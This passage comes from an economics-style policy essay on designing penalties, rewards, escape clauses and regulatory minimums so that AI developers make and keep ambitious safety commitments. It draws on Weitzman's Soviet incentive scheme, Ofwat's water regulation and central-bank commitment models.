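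Critics could compare OpenAI's conduct during its slowdown with its policy, because the company had written down what a Critical model can do and what must follow. Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, so a critic who thinks it ended too early won't be able to point to a broken promise.

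## Can a forfeit be designed so that ambitious promises still pay?

Soviet factory managers once earned a bonus for meeting a production target, so they promised little, telling planners that their factories could not produce much in order to get an easy target. A reform that began in 1971 let each manager choose the target and paid more for choosing a higher one. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Weitzman worked out which target a sensible manager would pick.

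The planners gave each factory a tentative target, a tentative bonus and three rates. A manager gained β for every unit added to the target and α for every unit produced above it, and lost γ for every unit of shortfall. If the tentative bonus is B and the tentative target is T₀, a manager who chooses a target of T and produces y receives:

- B + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if output reaches the target
- B + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if output falls short

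The scheme works only if α, the reward rate for exceeding a promise, is smaller than β, the reward rate for the promise itself, and β is smaller than γ, the penalty rate for falling short. If α were larger than β, managers would promise as little as possible and then exceed it. If β were larger than γ, they would promise the impossible and pay the penalty out of the reward. The official instructions set γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below β.

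A manager who knows exactly what the factory can produce should promise exactly that. A manager who is unsure can ask what happens if the target goes up by one unit. If the factory beats the target anyway, that unit earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If the factory falls short, the extra unit earns β but costs γ, a loss of γ − β. The manager should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss. If m is the chance of missing the target, that happens when:

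(1 − m)(β − α) = m(γ − β), so m = (β − α) / (γ − α)

Suppose an AI developer is offered the same three rates for weeks of testing. It expects to complete between 4 and 12 weeks of careful tests before a release, with every length equally likely and outside its control. A promise of six weeks then has a 25% chance of failing.

| α | β | γ | Chance of missing | Weeks promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
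| 1 | 2 | 5 | 25% | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 12.5% | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 4 or fewer |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 9 makes the developer promise a week less, as Goetz and Scott would expect. Raising the reward for ambition from 2 to 3 restores the lost week. With no reward, the developer promises only what it is certain to deliver. California's law is close to this last case because it fines developers for breaking their frameworks and pays them nothing for writing demanding ones, though a demanding framework may still earn goodwill.

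The data-entry workers in the experiment by Kaur and others were in a similar position. They chose a daily output target and earned only half the usual rate if they missed it, with no bonus for choosing a higher target. They met their targets 97% of the time, according to Branch and Mosenkis, in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*

The reward has a limit, though. With β at 3 and γ at 9, the promise is back to six weeks, but it fails as often as it did at the start. As long as the result depends on luck, the developer can make a more ambitious promise only by accepting a lower chance of keeping it.

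In Weitzman's model, a penalty discourages ambitious promises less when managers can make up a shortfall through extra effort. Suppose the developer can hire more testers and complete any missing week at a cost of 5. That is cheaper than a penalty of 9, so it always makes up the shortfall, and 5 replaces γ in the formula. Raising β from 2 to 3 then raises its promise from six weeks to eight and average testing from 8.25 weeks to 9, and it always delivers at least what it promised. Once the penalty exceeds the cost of catching up, raising it further doesn't shrink the promise.

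Weitzman thought β should reflect the value of a unit that others were counting on, α the value of an unexpected unit, and γ the damage when a promised unit fails to arrive. Soviet planners cared a great deal about promises because one factory's output was another's raw material, and unexpected steel was of little use. But an unpromised week of safety testing protects people about as well as a promised one, which suggests setting α close to β. With α at 1.8, β at 2 and γ at 5, the developer would promise only about four and a half weeks, but that would be acceptable because the reward for extra weeks would give it a good reason to keep testing.

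Managers who dislike risk choose lower targets than the formula predicts. Weitzman also noted reports that some factories had trouble understanding the procedure, and he could not yet say how well it worked in practice.

### What could reward an ambitious promise?

In the delay example, β was the goodwill outsiders gave the firm, worth 2 for each week of delay they expected. The difficulty is finding someone who would deliberately pay an AI developer for ambitious promises.

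One possible forfeit is legal protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. *Liability for misuse of models*, a forum post outlining the plan, adds that the private bodies would audit each developer once a year.

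A developer either qualifies for this reward or doesn't, so the reward gives it a reason to reach the standard but none to go beyond it. A legislature could instead grant wider protection for more demanding promises, but that is speculation and not part of Ball's plan. ARI objects to such protection in general, arguing that compliance with a federal regime should not create immunity or a safe harbor. The objection matters here because liability for harm already gives developers a reason to be careful, and this reward would remove some of that liability.

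Existing law may even slightly increase the legal risk for developers that promise more. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. A safeguard that several developers promise voluntarily can become the standard that a court later applies to all of them.

Water companies in England and Wales can earn money directly for ambitious plans. They have local monopolies, so a regulator, Ofwat, limits their prices, and each company submits a business plan before Ofwat sets the limits. Ofwat's *PR24 signposting document for quality and ambition assessment* (2023) says that it grades the plans to encourage "high quality and stretching proposals". *Reflections in the water*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes draft rules under which a company with an "outstanding" plan would earn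 an extra 0.3 percentage points of return on its regulated equity, and one whose plan was inadequate or lacked ambition would lose up to the same amount. For a company with £1 billion of regulated equity, 0.3 points is £3 million a year.

Oxera's *Ofwat's Draft Determinations for England and Wales water companies* (2024) reports that Severn Trent and South West Water received the top grade in 2024. They would get the money only if they met certain commitments. That condition is sensible, because plans can change once the regulator has relied on them. In 2025 Ofwat complained that some companies disputing their new price limits had "resiled" from the plans it had used to set those limits and gone back to earlier versions. Ofwat is a party to the disputes, so the companies may see this differently. Still, a reward for promising invites this behavior unless those who go back on their promises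 have to return the reward.

Governments could also reward ambition when choosing suppliers. *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* examined highway contracts that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. For some of them, the state judged bids on both price and promised completion time, so offering a faster schedule improved a contractor's chance of winning. Those projects finished 30% to 40% sooner than similar ones, and commuters gained more than the state paid for the extra speed.

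A government buying AI services might similarly give points for longer testing or independent evaluation. This is speculation, and few people can tell whether a developer tested carefully, whereas anyone can see whether a road is open. The contract would also have to be large enough to matter to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

### Escape clauses

A developer may promise more if it knows that the promise won't ruin it in an emergency. Economists have studied this problem in central banks. Politicians are tempted to create jobs by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Workers and businesses anticipate this and raise wages and prices, so the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. A politician can fix this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

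Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model offers a compromise. According to the abstract of *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, the politician keeps the power to dismiss the banker but is harmed by using it. Suppose dismissal would do the politician 10 units of harm through lost trust. In a mild recession, the banker's strictness does the politician 4 units of harm, so the banker can safely ignore complaints. In a crisis, the same strictness would do 25, so the banker loosens policy until the remaining harm is only 10. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, emphasizes that the politician never dismisses the banker in this model. The threat is enough to make the banker loosen policy in extreme cases while staying firm in ordinary ones.

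The same idea can be applied to the delay example. Suppose that a close race excuses the firm from its promise, and that an independent body can verify whether a race is happening. The firm then promises ten weeks at any forfeit of 10 or more. In normal times it keeps the promise, because the delay costs 10 and the forfeit is at least as much. In a race it releases the model and pays nothing. Outsiders expect a delay of eight weeks on average, which earns the firm 16 and costs it 8 on average. Its average profit is therefore 8 whether the forfeit is 10 or 500. Without this exception, the firm makes no promise at any forfeit above 40.

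This fails if nobody checks whether a race is real, because the firm will then claim one in normal times too and release at once. Outsiders can work this out, so the promise is worth nothing to them, however large the forfeit.

Partial checking helps in proportion to how often investigators catch false claims. If they catch one in four, a forfeit of 20 costs a dishonest firm only 5 on average, and the longest promise outsiders will believe is five weeks. Making a ten-week promise believable again takes a forfeit of 40, or 200 if investigators catch only one false claim in twenty. Even if investigators wrongly rejected one real race in ten, a forfeit of 40 would cost an honest firm only 0.8 on average, and it would still make 7.2.

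But an escape clause can also weaken a promise the firm would have kept. In the version of the example where a week of delay during a race costs 5, a firm facing a forfeit of 50 promises ten weeks of delay and keeps the promise even in a race, for a profit of 2. With the clause its profit is 8, so it prefers the clause, and average delay falls from ten weeks to eight. Whether that matters depends on how much good a delay does during a race, and Karnofsky doubts that one company's pause does much.

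Verifying a race requires knowing what rivals have built but not released. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal system in which developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report important changes within four business days. A government might learn what it needs from these reports, although ARI doesn't suggest using them for this purpose.

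The verifier would also have to be quick. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before a model is released. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI could finish its tests on time. A race verifier with a similar deadline would excuse every developer whenever it fell behind.

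Charging the firm to use the clause removes the need for verification. If the firm must pay 10 each time, it gains nothing by lying in normal times and will still pay in a race. This charge is the same as the modest forfeit in the original example, and it is the version closest to Lohmann's model. Someone must set the price well, because the firm would use the clause all the time if it cost much less than 10 and would promise nothing if it cost more than 40.

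An escape clause can also help cause the crisis that triggers it. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) describes this risk for countries that fix their exchange rate but may change it in a crisis. Even if the political penalty for changing it is set exactly right, the result depends on what people expect. Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes devaluation more attractive. The country can end up worse off than if it could never change the rate. An escape clause for AI races might have the same flaw. If rivals expect a developer to abandon its delay as soon as they get close, they have less reason to hold back, and their hurry creates the race that excuses the developer from its promise.

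Somebody also has to judge the excuse fairly. Lohmann (2003) contrasts voters, who can punish a politician severely but can't follow complicated reasons, with experts, who understand the reasons but have less power. Germany's central bank announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained each miss to specialists and its reputation didn't suffer. Karnofsky complained that people treated any loosening of Anthropic's policy as dishonorable, which describes a much less forgiving audience.

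### A minimum that an outsider sets

A law can stop firms from promising little. In the delay example, the firm promised nothing when the forfeit was 50. If a regulator required it to promise ten weeks at that forfeit, it would delay in normal times and pay the forfeit in a race, so outsiders would get eight weeks of delay on average. The firm would lose 2 on average, or 18 if nobody gave it credit for a compulsory promise. It would have to accept that loss or stop building such models in the regulator's jurisdiction.

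ARI proposes something like this for developers that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. Each framework would have to cover five risk areas and define its danger thresholds by what a model does or how it performs in tests. Examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. California's law has no equivalent of the second check.

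An outsider can also set a minimum stake, as the bank did in John's savings experiment, where most savers chose exactly the minimum. Branch and Mosenkis warn that raising such minimums requires detailed knowledge of the people they apply to and ties up money those people might need in an emergency. A regulator has an easier task because it has only a handful of developers to study, but the developers know more about their models than the regulator does. ARI accepts this and would give developers a say in the standards without letting them write them.

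In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that copied the best existing practice on every measure of risk governance (who is responsible for decisions and how others check them) would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. A regulator could therefore raise the minimum for governance a long way by requiring only what some company's framework already includes. There is much less to copy for risk analysis and evaluation, where adopting every best practice would yield only 39%.

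The main weakness is the ratchet principle (Weitzman 1980, *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*). When planners base next year's target on this year's performance, a factory that does well gets a harder target. Under ARI's plan, a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the regulator to require it in the next round, so developers have a reason not to disclose good safeguards. The Soviet reform reduced this problem by fixing the rates for five years, but a five-year-old safety standard would be badly out of date in AI. The effect might be weaker for AI developers than for Soviet factories, because a higher minimum also raises costs for the developer's rivals.

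### An enforceable minimum beside public goals

A developer could make a few modest promises enforceable and publish more ambitious goals separately, as Anthropic has done with its roadmap. Branch and Mosenkis suggest that penalties may be better at holding people to a good standard than at pushing them to do better than before. The data-entry workers, for example, seem to have used their targets to stop themselves from going home early.

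Goals can turn into rules over time. Wildeford describes how airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and how those practices later became the basis of federal regulation. But this process took decades, and it isn't guaranteed to happen. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in early 2025 it removed the promise, citing competition and geopolitics.

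The weakness of this design is that the developer decides where each promise goes. Breaking a promise can lead to a fine if it is on the enforceable list, but at most to some embarrassment if it is on the list of goals. This may be why OpenAI's detailed safeguards stayed in its voluntary document. A regulator could move goals onto the enforceable list once a developer has met them, but a developer that expected this would set easier goals.

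### Forfeits that grow with the shortfall

A fixed forfeit gives a developer that is going to miss its target no reason to keep the miss small. Suppose that in the delay example the first four weeks of a race cost the firm only 1 each, because its rival isn't ready yet, and the other six cost 10 each. Keeping a ten-week promise would cost 64. With a fixed forfeit of 20, the firm releases the model immediately, and outsiders get no delay in a race.

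If the firm instead owes 2 for every missing week, it waits four weeks and pays 12 for the other six. Average delay rises from 8 to 8.8 weeks and the firm's profit from 4 to 6.4, so both sides do better. But if every race week costs the same, charging by the week changes nothing, because the firm delivers either all the weeks or none.

The water regulator Ofwat already makes companies pay for missing its targets. According to its *Water companies to return £114m to customers for under-performance*, most companies missed targets for 2022/23, and Ofwat cut what they could collect from customers the following year. The misses show that penalties don't guarantee delivery, though they do give customers something back.

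This design needs a shortfall that can be measured in units. Weeks of testing and liters of leaked water are easy to count, but protection against theft is not. A developer that installs three of four promised locks may leave its model as easy to steal as one with no locks, in which case a quarter of the full penalty would be far too small. The developer could also reduce its total penalty by choosing how the units are counted, as companies did when they set late target dates in their bonds.

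### A cost for weakening a promise later

These forfeits have little force if the developer can rewrite the promise before breaking it. In the delay example, suppose the firm could shorten its promise for free after learning whether it faced a race. It would do so even in normal times, so outsiders would expect no delay, even with a forfeit of 500. If shortening the promise cost the firm 20, it would keep its ten-week promise in normal times and pay to shorten it in a race, so average delay would return to eight weeks. The effective penalty is the smaller of the forfeit and the charge for rewriting.

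The forfeit needn't be money. A legislature could make a weaker framework take effect only after several months, so that a developer couldn't change the rules for a model it was about to release. California's law imposes no such wait. Some developers seem to use this kind of freedom, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. ARI's plan would stop developers from falling below the previous minimum, but a developer that had promised more than the minimum could still drop back to it.

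Germany's central bank again provides a precedent. The national government wanted to change how the bank worked in the 1950s and again after reunification in 1990. Regional governments could resist, so the national government got most of what it wanted only after delays and political difficulty. Lohmann considers this better than the gold standard, a simple, rigid promise that did great economic damage when it broke down. An AI developer could likewise have to get an outside body's agreement before weakening a promise, which would still allow sensible changes.

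A developer knows about the charge for weakening a promise when it writes the promise, so the charge can lead it to promise less. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the cost of going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones. Likewise, the firm in the delay example promises nothing if both the forfeit and the charge for rewriting are above 40. Somebody must also decide which changes count as weakening, which is difficult when a new promise is stricter in some respects and looser in others, as OpenAI's second framework is compared with its first.
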